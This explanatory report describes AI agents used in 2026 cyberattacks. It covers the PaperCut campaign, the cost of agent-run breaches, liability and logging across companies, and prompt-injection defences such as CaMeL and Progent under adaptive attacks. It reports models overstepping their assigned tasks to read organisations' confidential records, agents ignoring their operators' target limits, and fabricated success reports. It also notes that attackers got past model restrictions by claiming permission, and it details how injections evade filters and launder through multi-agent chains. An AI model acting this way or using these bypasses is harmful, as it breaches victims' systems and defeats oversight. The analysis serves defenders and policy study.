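Critics complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's network addresses, which other organisations can search for in their own logs. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an academic commentary, notes that Anthropic's report lacked them. The Stack describes a wider backlash, in which Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

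The complaint about evidence is fair. Anthropic inferred the model's share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and outsiders could not check the estimate. Anthropic could also see only the group's use of Claude, not its use of other tools. But missing indicators do not show that the intrusions never happened. The attackers in a larger campaign a year later left far more evidence for outsiders to examine.

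### The PaperCut campaign of 2026

PaperCut makes software that schools, companies and other organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, it released emergency fixes for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI to develop an attack on servers whose owners had not installed the fixes.

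GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, had been tracking one of this attacker's servers since July. The company reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker sets up an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Administrator control of that organisation's Windows network |
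| 1 September, 08:30 | The full campaign starts and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 23:12 | The total passes 223 servers |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers and identified 395 organisations in 48 countries that owned them. Education accounted for 204 of the servers, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are schools and universities.

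The attacker collected credentials from 280 of the servers but gained administrator control of the whole network at only 12 organisations. The attacker had not followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked, so the other organisations did not necessarily withstand the attack. Gaining full control of a network took between 5 and 144 minutes.

The four hours between the empty workspace and the first break-in are better evidence of what agents contributed than the figure of 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Developing and debugging an attack normally takes skilled labour, whereas an ordinary script can send a finished attack to many addresses at once. Before those 26 seconds began, the attacker already had a tested attack and a list of vulnerable servers. CISA's *Malicious Actors Exploit CVE-2023-27350 in PaperCut MF and NG* describes criminals exploiting an earlier PaperCut flaw in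 2023, before today's agents existed.

### How investigators know that agents did the work

The best evidence comes from a directory of working files that an attacker left open to the internet. The security firm Blackpoint found it while investigating an attack on one PaperCut server. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes progress notes in which an assistant recorded its work for somebody else. In one note it mentioned material "requested by user", and in another it wrote that the user had interrupted a scan. The notes listed finished work, obstacles and next steps, so a later session could continue where the last one had stopped.

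The files also show that, after one round, 291 failed attempts were grouped by cause in the campaign's notes. Later rounds retried groups of targets with changes suited to each problem, and one correction to the code made the attack work on eight more systems. The software could handle 200 targets at a time and retry failures up to 100 times. Much of this was conventional automation, but reading the errors, rewriting the code and choosing which targets to retry normally takes human effort. Blackpoint concludes that AI mainly reduced this effort and did not invent new techniques.

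GreyNoise identified the set-up as hundreds of agents using a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. It told SC Media that the overwhelming majority of tasks were autonomous, with a few apparent human interruptions. But Blackpoint writes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation", because it recovered no evidence of a model discovering a new flaw and choosing hundreds of targets by itself. Both companies can be right, since people may have made only a few of the decisions but still made the most important ones.

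The agents also disobeyed the attacker, who had told them to avoid 28 countries. Twenty of the compromised servers were in eight of those countries, nine of them in South Africa and five in Brazil. Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep four of the eight countries off new target lists, so the attacker had probably noticed. An attacker who wants to avoid angering a particular government therefore takes a risk by delegating to agents.

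### What a break-in costs

A simple calculation shows why cheap labour matters so much to an attacker. The number of organisations breached is

(budget − preparation) × success rate ÷ cost per attempt.

The figures in the table are invented, on the assumption that agents make preparation and each attempt cheaper but succeed only half as often as a skilled person.

| | Skilled people | Agents |
|---|---|---|
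| Budget | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Preparation | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $200 | $9 |
| Attempts | 20 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 10% | 5% |
| Organisations breached | 2 | 50 |
| Average cost per breach | $5,000 | $200 |

Most of the gain comes from the lower cost per attempt. If only that cost fell, to $9, the attacker would breach about 44 organisations, compared with four or five if only preparation became cheaper. Agents that fail 95% of the time can therefore be a better investment than experts who fail 90% of the time.

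Agents also make smaller organisations worth attacking. Once preparation is complete, each additional breach costs a skilled team $2,000 on average but costs the agents' owner only $180. Only the agents' owner would therefore profit from attacking a school whose data would bring in $1,000.

Fabricated results like Claude's reduce the advantage. Suppose the agents report two successes for every real breach, and a person charges $50 to check each report. Each real breach then costs another $100, so the same budget pays for 32 breaches instead of 50.

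A real campaign in autumn 2026 was even cheaper, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found that attackers had left their copies of Cairn, an open-source program for coordinating agents, exposed on the internet, which let him watch them work. One attacker, a Chinese speaker, gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters and directed them to attack online shops in four countries. Over about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded with more than 100, including those of the manufacturers Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins.

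Fagerland estimated that the attacker spent about $5,000 on model use, or $50 per successful break-in. About 8% of attempts succeeded, so each attempt cost roughly $4. The estimate leaves out the attacker's time and other expenses. A successful break-in may also be worth little. SharkNinja said that its site contained only product support information, and Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took.

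The successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours each, so 100 of them took about 2,300 hours in total. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to do that much work. The agents did it in three weeks, so they must have had between four and five successful break-ins under way at any time, on average, in addition to the attempts that failed.

### Measuring offensive ability

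No single test captures how dangerous an attacker's agents are. The best figures from 2026 measure different parts of an attack.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's runs of ExploitGym | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | At least one model had solved 700 of 898 tasks (78%) |
| 31 August | GreyNoise | Time from an empty workspace to a real break-in | Just under four hours |
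| 25 September to mid-October | Claims Journal | Breaking into real websites with minimal instructions | More than 100 of over 1,200 |

The ExploitGym score combines several models and does not measure the ability to find flaws. Nobody was defending the target programs. The other two results come from real attacks, but they depend on which victims the attackers chose and how well those victims had protected themselves. None of the three results shows how well agents would perform against a well-defended network.

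Some attacks fail, although failures get less attention. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an operator whose agent selected targets, obtained attack tools and started attacks without human help. The agent's first attempts to exploit the targets failed.

Researchers disagree about how much these tools help unskilled attackers. Cisco Talos, another security research group, studied attackers' requests to AI models, using logs the attackers had left behind. It found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined the result. Novices built working tools with few functions and struggled to improve them, while experts built highly effective systems. One operator who understood little about programming still got a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic, and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked television devices.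 The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so they may not represent the most capable attackers.

The security company CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). This forecast is compatible with Talos's finding, which describes past attacks. The campaign that Fagerland watched gives the forecast some support because the agents needed so little direction, but a short instruction does not prove that its author lacked skill.

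Agent-run campaigns had become common by late 2026. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported on a financially motivated attacker in September. That month, the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented break-ins at 25 companies and the theft of at least 600,000 credit card records. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Dekel and Fakterman's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026) tracks attackers who relied on standard tools, as those in the espionage campaign did. The FBI has recorded such campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October.

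### Agents working for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities. Cisco Talos found many people using AI to look for software flaws and report them, often for the rewards companies offer. A developer who learns of a flaw this way can fix it before a criminal finds it.

Agents also speed up investigations. Hugging Face's agents reconstructed the July attack from its records, identified the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It ran the model on its own machines, which kept the attackers' data and the exposed credentials inside the company. It now advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. Anthropic also used Claude to analyse the large volume of data from the GTG-1002 investigation.

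Restrictions on commercial models can put defenders at a disadvantage. They blocked Hugging Face's investigators, while Talos found that attackers could often bypass them just by claiming to have permission. When one model refused, an attacker switched to an uncensored one. The PaperCut attacker used OpenAI's harness but not its models, so any refusals built into those models had no effect. Restrictions can still help a developer notice misuse of its own service, as Anthropic did in 2025, but they cannot keep capable agents away from attackers.

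### Which side has gained more?

Public evidence from September 2025 to early December 2026 suggests that agents have helped attackers more than defenders. Attackers broke into hundreds of organisations at low cost, while the best-documented benefit for defenders is faster investigation after a break-in. In the hypothetical cost example, defenders would have to cut the agents' success rate from 5% to 0.2% to bring breaches back down to two.

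The comparison is biased, however, because successful attacks are easier to count than attacks that never happened. Nobody knows how many break-ins developers prevented by fixing flaws that agents found. Investigators also learned of several campaigns only because the attackers had left their own systems exposed, so more careful attackers may be missing from the record.

Finding flaws faster will not help much if organisations are slow to install the fixes. PaperCut's customers had five days to install the fixes before the full campaign began. Even immediate installation would not stop every attack. According to a VulnCheck analysis cited by GreyNoise, about 29% of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2025 were exploited on or before the day they were made public. Defenders had at least some time to act on the other 71%, but attackers' agents are likely to shorten that time.

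Ordinary precautions still worked against agents in some cases. A Cloudflare web firewall stopped the PaperCut attacker at one target, and security software at other victims blocked some of the attacker's tools.

Defenders could gain the advantage over several years, because a developer can fix a flaw for all customers at once, while an attacker has to break into each customer separately. That depends on customers receiving fixes within hours and developers using agents to find flaws before releasing software. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 cover too short a period to show whether this will happen.

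## Who can trace, undo and answer for harm that crosses a boundary?

Suppose a warehouse company stores gloves for a supplier, and the supplier bills a hospital for whatever the warehouse delivers. All three use agents. The warehouse's agent misreads a record and reports a delivery of 4,000 boxes instead of 400. At $10 a box, the supplier's agent sends an invoice for $40,000, and the hospital's agent pays it. The hospital has overpaid by $36,000. Somebody has to find the error, recover the money and decide who bears any loss.

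### What each log contains

| Company | What its log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Scans of 400 boxes, and a message reporting 4,000 | What the supplier did with the message |
| Supplier | The message reporting 4,000, and an invoice for $40,000 | The scans of 400 boxes |
| Hospital | The invoice, and a payment of $40,000 | Where the quantity came from |

Only the warehouse's log contains both the correct number and the wrong one, and the warehouse has no reason to check it because it has lost nothing.

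The supplier's agent may have read 30 documents before it wrote the invoice, and a language model's output doesn't show which of them a figure came from. The supplier can test a suspected source by replaying the job. If the invoice comes to $40,000 in 19 of 20 replays with the original message, and in none of 20 after an engineer changes 4,000 to 400 in that message, the message almost certainly caused the error. The test needs the complete text that the agent read and the same version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn. A more reliable method is to have ordinary code copy the quantity from a fixed field into the invoice and record its source, so that the model never handles the number.

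Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, expects organisations to track such intermediate steps when personal data is involved. Knowing a system's inputs and outputs is not enough, according to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), a report on the agency's guidance. Iglesias adds in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the organisation responsible for the data must document how it flows between systems.

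### Joining the logs

To join the three logs, an investigator first needs an identifier that travels with the order. Trace Context, a web standard, uses a 32-character code that each program copies into its next request. If all three companies log the code, an investigator can find the warehouse's message, the invoice and the payment with one search. The link breaks if one company drops the code or merges several deliveries into one invoice. Without a shared identifier, investigators have to compare whatever traces the agents left, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

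The records also have to be reliable evidence in a dispute. If the warehouse's agent signs its message with a cryptographic key, the warehouse cannot credibly deny having sent the figure, and the supplier cannot alter it unnoticed, though the figure may still be wrong.

Nor does it stop the warehouse from deleting an awkward entry in its own log. A tamper-evident log exposes such deletions by linking the entries. For each new entry *e*, software calculates a short fingerprint *h* from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

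h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Changing entry 57 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The warehouse could still recalculate the whole chain, so it has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If it does this every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. The fingerprints won't reveal an event that the warehouse never logged.

A company can prove that an entry is in its log without showing other companies the rest. To do this, it arranges the fingerprints of its entries in a tree, as the public logs of website certificates do. If the warehouse's log has a million entries, it needs to disclose only about 20 fingerprints to prove that one of them belongs to the log.

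All of this technology existed before language-model agents. The hard part is getting unconnected companies to adopt it, and to keep records long enough, before anything goes wrong. If the warehouse deletes its logs after 30 days and the hospital discovers the overpayment on day 60, the evidence may be gone.

### Victims that noticed nothing

Joined logs help only if somebody knows there is something to investigate. A notice dated 15 October 2026 in the *Advisories* of CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, describes cases in which none of the victims knew. AI providers had voluntarily told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The models went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

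They got in with credentials and connection settings exposed in configuration files, public code repositories and overly permissive cloud roles. None of the affected organisations detected the access. In every case, the provider found it while reviewing its own records.

A login with a valid credential can look normal in the victim's log, but the provider's transcripts may show how the agent found the credential and why it used it. The party that caused the harm may therefore hold the better evidence. CERT-In learned of these intrusions because the providers looked for them and chose to report them, so its notice cannot show how many others the providers missed.

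### What one side can undo

Spain's first reported breach of this kind illustrates the difference between data that an agent changes and data that it reads. AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, dated 14 September 2026, describes an attack that reportedly used an agent based on a well-known language model. The agent searched for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then found flaws in the application by itself, which let it modify personal data and access invoices. The agency stresses that this account comes from the affected organisation and still needs analysis.

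If the account is right, the organisation can correct the modified data from a backup, but it cannot undo the disclosure of the invoices to whoever ran the agent. If the agent altered records at 10:00 and staff noticed at 16:00, rolling back to the 10:00 copy would also erase six hours of genuine changes, unless staff can use the log to separate them from the agent's.

Rollback works best within one database, where software can treat several steps as a single transaction and cancel them together. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed an alternative for long-running jobs, in which each step has a compensating step that reverses its effect as far as possible. For example, a cancellation compensates for a booking, and a refund for a payment. When a job spans several companies, most compensating steps need another party's help.

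| What the agent did | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a supplier | The supplier refunds the money | A delay, or the whole loss if the recipient has vanished |
| Booked a carrier | The carrier cancels the booking | Perhaps a cancellation fee |
| Sent confidential data | The recipient deletes it | Whatever the recipient learned, and any hidden copies |

If five companies each have to reverse one step, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of a complete reversal is 0.9^5, or 59%.

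Repairs can also fail because they are incomplete. CERT-In's notice covers a separate criminal campaign that used agents against Indian organisations. According to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), victims that only partly fixed their weaknesses suffered another, larger attack within days.

A cooling-off period avoids some of these problems. If the hospital's payment took effect only after 24 hours, the hospital could cancel it before then without the supplier's consent. But the delay only helps if somebody compares the invoice with the delivery during those 24 hours. Delays also add up along a chain. If three companies each wait a day before acting, the last one acts three days late, which matters to a hospital that has run out of gloves.

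Buyers can also exploit a free right to cancel. An agent could order from five suppliers and keep only the cheapest deal, or cancel whenever the market price fell. Suppliers would probably respond by raising prices or charging cancellation fees. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but businesses generally have to agree cancellation terms with each other.

A company that is technically able to reverse a deal may not have the right to do so. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the cancellation breached Quoine's contract with B2C2, the trader that had profited, because the contract made completed trades irreversible.

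### Who might be liable

The hospital may be able to recover its $36,000 without proving fault. Many legal systems require a recipient to return money paid by mistake, and the supplier has no claim to payment for 3,600 boxes that never arrived. This remedy is worth little if the money went to a thief. The hospital would then have to look for somebody else whose failure contributed to the loss.

| Party | Possible failure | Likely defence |
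|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Testing or selling a model with known dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards | The deployer removed safeguards or gave the agent too much access |
| Deployer, which runs the agent | Granting excessive authority, or failing to monitor the agent | The developer or tool supplier concealed a flaw |
| Tool supplier | Distributing a malicious or defective tool | An attacker altered the tool, or a contract limits liability |
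| Compromised party | Leaving credentials exposed, which also endangered others | An exposed credential is not permission to use it |

A compromised party can be both a victim and a defendant. The Indian organisations had a grievance against the AI providers, but their own customers might ask why working credentials were in a public repository.

The fact that a model was involved does not settle whether its developer is responsible. In the Spanish case, the AEPD points out that the attacker's use of a model does not mean that the model or its provider was compromised, or that the tool was built for malicious purposes. European data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Iglesias notes that assigning these roles requires specific analysis when an agent uses outside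 services or is itself another company's service.

Developers of consumer products face stricter rules in some places. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require claimants to prove fault. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help the hospital.

### Duties to report

Some reporting laws apply to the organisation that suffers a breach, while newer ones apply to the developer of the AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the reporting deadlines in the two American state laws.

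| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Controller of the personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, where feasible |
| India's 2022 cyber-incident directions | Companies, public bodies and service providers | 6 hours after noticing an incident or learning of it |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier AI developers | 15 days |
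| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours |

A short reporting deadline does little when organisations are slow to discover an intrusion. India's six-hour rule could not help those that never noticed one. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering its agents' role, but ten days after the break-in began. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Developers would have to search their records regularly to shorten such delays.

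The state laws may also leave many intrusions unreported, because they cover only "critical safety incidents". California's definition mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk. It includes a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether SB 53 required a report. Reports also go to the state, so the organisation whose records an agent read may not hear about the intrusion.

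### Lawsuits and official inquiries

California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack (the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). It sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

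Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The count does not measure how serious the other 79 were. California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. Civil penalties go to public authorities, so a victory for California would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published.

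The two sides' accounts differ on at least one checkable fact, which is who alerted whom. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, its own staff found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July and alerted Hugging Face.

Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days before California sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of other incidents, including access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for groups that no agent attacked.

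Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Act would apply to a model on sale but not to the unreleased one that did most of the damage.

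These claims have very different standing.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Both companies and outside investigators | Admitted |
| Models read Indian organisations' records | Providers' disclosures to CERT-In | Disclosed by the providers themselves |
| An agent modified personal data in Spain | The affected organisation | Reported to the regulator, which had still to analyse it in September |
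| The attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable and a public nuisance | California | Allegation |
| The Commission will investigate Anthropic and OpenAI | Bloomberg | Press report of a plan |

### Is existing law enough?

Bonta, California's attorney general, argues that existing law is adequate. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes him comparing AI to a car or a toy, which nobody may build or test without proper safeguards if it can hurt people. Negligence law supports this view because it examines how carefully a company behaved, so a court need not decide what an agent wanted. OpenAI had switched off filters, seen agents misuse its systems in May and June, and let the test continue after an alert. A court can assess those decisions much as it would a chemical company's.

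In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Florida has likewise relied on established law in suing OpenAI. The state's claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but the case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, not break-ins.

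The opposing argument is strongest in criminal law. The main access offences in America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act require intent, and no published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. An agent cannot be a defendant. A serious intrusion could therefore occur without anyone having committed the offence that a human intruder would have committed. This problem does not arise when a person orders an attack, as somebody reportedly did in Spain, but investigators still have to find that person.

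In the Quoine case, Singapore's judges had to decide whether a trader knew that the prices were a mistake, so they examined what its programmer had known and intended when writing the software. That made sense because the program followed fixed rules. But the developer of a language-model agent may know nothing about the deal it later makes, and the principal may know only the goal.

Foreseeability is also hard to apply to agents. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. If a victim had to prove that the developer could have predicted the exact sequence of events, almost no claim would succeed, since hardly anyone would have predicted a message board inside a software store. But if it were enough to show that agents sometimes do unexpected things, every harm would be foreseeable and negligence would become liability without fault. Under the usual test, each published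 incident makes it harder for developers to argue that similar harm was unforeseeable.

OpenAI's reply to California therefore both helps and hurts its case. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but it can hardly have been surprised. An American appeals court held in the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932) that tugboat owners could be negligent for failing to carry radios even though few of their competitors carried them.

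Existing law is probably enough for a case like Hugging Face, in which one company developed the model, ran the agents and kept most of the records. It fits the glove invoice less well, because each company may have behaved reasonably and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak in Los Angeles. If a negligence claim over the invoice failed, who pays would depend on the companies' contracts, if they have any that cover their agents.

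Even a sound legal claim needs evidence. California could subpoena OpenAI before suing, but a private company usually has to sue before it can subpoena anyone, and to sue it must know whose agent caused the harm.

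## Which defences work, and which of them can one organisation apply alone?

A hospital that has paid a thief usually needs a bank, a supplier or a court to get its money back, so it has good reason to prevent the payment. It can try to make its agent's model resist hostile text, and it can limit what the agent is able to do if the text still fools the model. It can also agree on safeguards with its suppliers and other partners. The evidence is strongest for limits that ordinary software enforces. The hospital can impose most of these alone, but they reduce the number of tasks its agent can finish.

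### Can the model resist?

The simplest defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text as untrusted, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks. A filter, usually a small separate model, reads incoming text first and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. Other defences test whether the incoming text can divert a model from its instructions. DataSentinel, for example, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text, and treats the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the word.

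Most of these defences did very well in their creators' tests, which often used attacks written in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to them. Automated attackers revised their messages after seeing the results, and over 500 people competed to beat some of the defences by hand. Two of the 12 are mainly meant to stop users from misusing a model. The table shows results for most of the other ten.

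| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwiching | Changes the prompt | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

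Fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. On a subset of scenarios, an automated search for attacks succeeded in 69%, while human participants between them succeeded in all. Many successful messages presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's own task, so they did not look like attacks.

These figures describe a worst case. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and after every attempt their search received each filter's confidence score, which a thief emailing a hospital would not see.

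*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic attacker, which learned only whether its messages had worked and had six rounds to improve them. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time, about half its 52.4% success rate with no defence. The choice of model can also make a defence look better than it is. Fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so any filter would have scored well.

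Vague requests were the most dangerous. Attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, such as a new postal address, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a to-do list said. A hostile entry on such a list can look like an ordinary task, because the user has already told the agent to follow the list. The hospital can reduce its risk by telling its agent which invoice to pay and how much, instead of asking it to deal with the supplier's email.

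Filters also block harmless text. With PIGuard or the Protect AI filter, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model that Ma and colleagues tested. A filter is still a cheap way to stop careless attackers, and the hospital can install one alone. But it should not rely on the filter to make it safe to give an agent access to its bank account.

### A request to pay a new account

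*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets a stricter standard. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a prominent attempt to build such an agent. It divides the work between two models and uses an ordinary program, called an interpreter, to control the tools.

Suppose a procurement officer asks the hospital's agent to pay the invoice in the glove supplier's latest email. A thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox and written that email. The thief asks for $4,000 to go to a new bank account and, in hidden text, tells the agent to send out patient records as well.

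1. A planning model reads the officer's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email. It records that the contents came from outside.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and account number. The hidden text may trick it into returning false values, but it cannot send patient records, and the program has no step that does so.
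4. The interpreter stores the two values with a label showing that they came from the email. The planning model never sees them.
5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the hospital's rules. One rule says that an account number must come from the hospital's own supplier register or from the officer. This one came from an email, so the interpreter stops the payment or asks the officer to approve it.

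Steps 1 to 4 protect the patient records but not the $4,000. The program was meant to pay whichever account the email named, so without the rule in step 5, CaMeL would pay the thief. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also credits the checks before each tool call with stopping attacks that alter a recipient's address. The hospital has to write such rules itself, but it does not need the supplier's cooperation.

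The label shows where the account number came from, but not whether the change is legitimate. A supplier that really had changed banks would trigger the same rule. Somebody at the hospital would then have to call the supplier on a phone number the hospital already had.

A sandbox would not catch this kind of attack if it allowed the tools the attack uses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that when a sandbox permits email, an injection can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the content of each message came from as well as whether the agent may send email.

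### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

CaMeL's main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. Its models read 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent's and wrote 2.7 times as much, which makes each task more expensive.

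Narisetty and colleagues object that such results came from fixed attacks, the same method that had made filters look strong. *AutoDojo* partly answers them by testing ten defences against an adaptive attacker. CaMeL was the most effective overall, although it also lost the most tasks on four of the five models. But the attacker did not know which defence it faced, and one who knew the hospital's rules could look for gaps in them.

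CaMeL's creators showed that an attacker can make it leak information indirectly, for example by deliberately triggering an error. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that labels can also go missing. Suppose the program marks an order "urgent" if an email contains a certain phrase. The planning model wrote the word "urgent", so the interpreter may label it as trusted even though the email determined whether it was used. CaMeL also does not stop a hostile document from causing a misleading summary that a person then acts on.

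Newer designs are meant to keep more of the agent's flexibility. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, and can update the list as the agent works. It can run as a separate layer, so an organisation can add it to an existing agent. In Ma and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, it cut the adaptive attacker's success rate from 52.4% to 7.7%. ROPE checks whether sensitive details, such as an account number, can be traced to the user. It reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points, but Ma and several of the same colleagues designed it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

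Narisetty and colleagues ran their own adaptive test of Progent on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers tried only one handwritten adaptive attack, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools of this kind.

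DRIFT shows the risk of relying on a model's judgement. It plans in advance but lets a model approve departures from the plan. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as fixed ones on every model Ma and colleagues tested, though their success rate never exceeded 9%.

### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if they all use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An entry in the database contained an instruction to email the same data to an outside address.

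The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the entry as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the hostile text and added a step that sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted just by passing from one agent to another.

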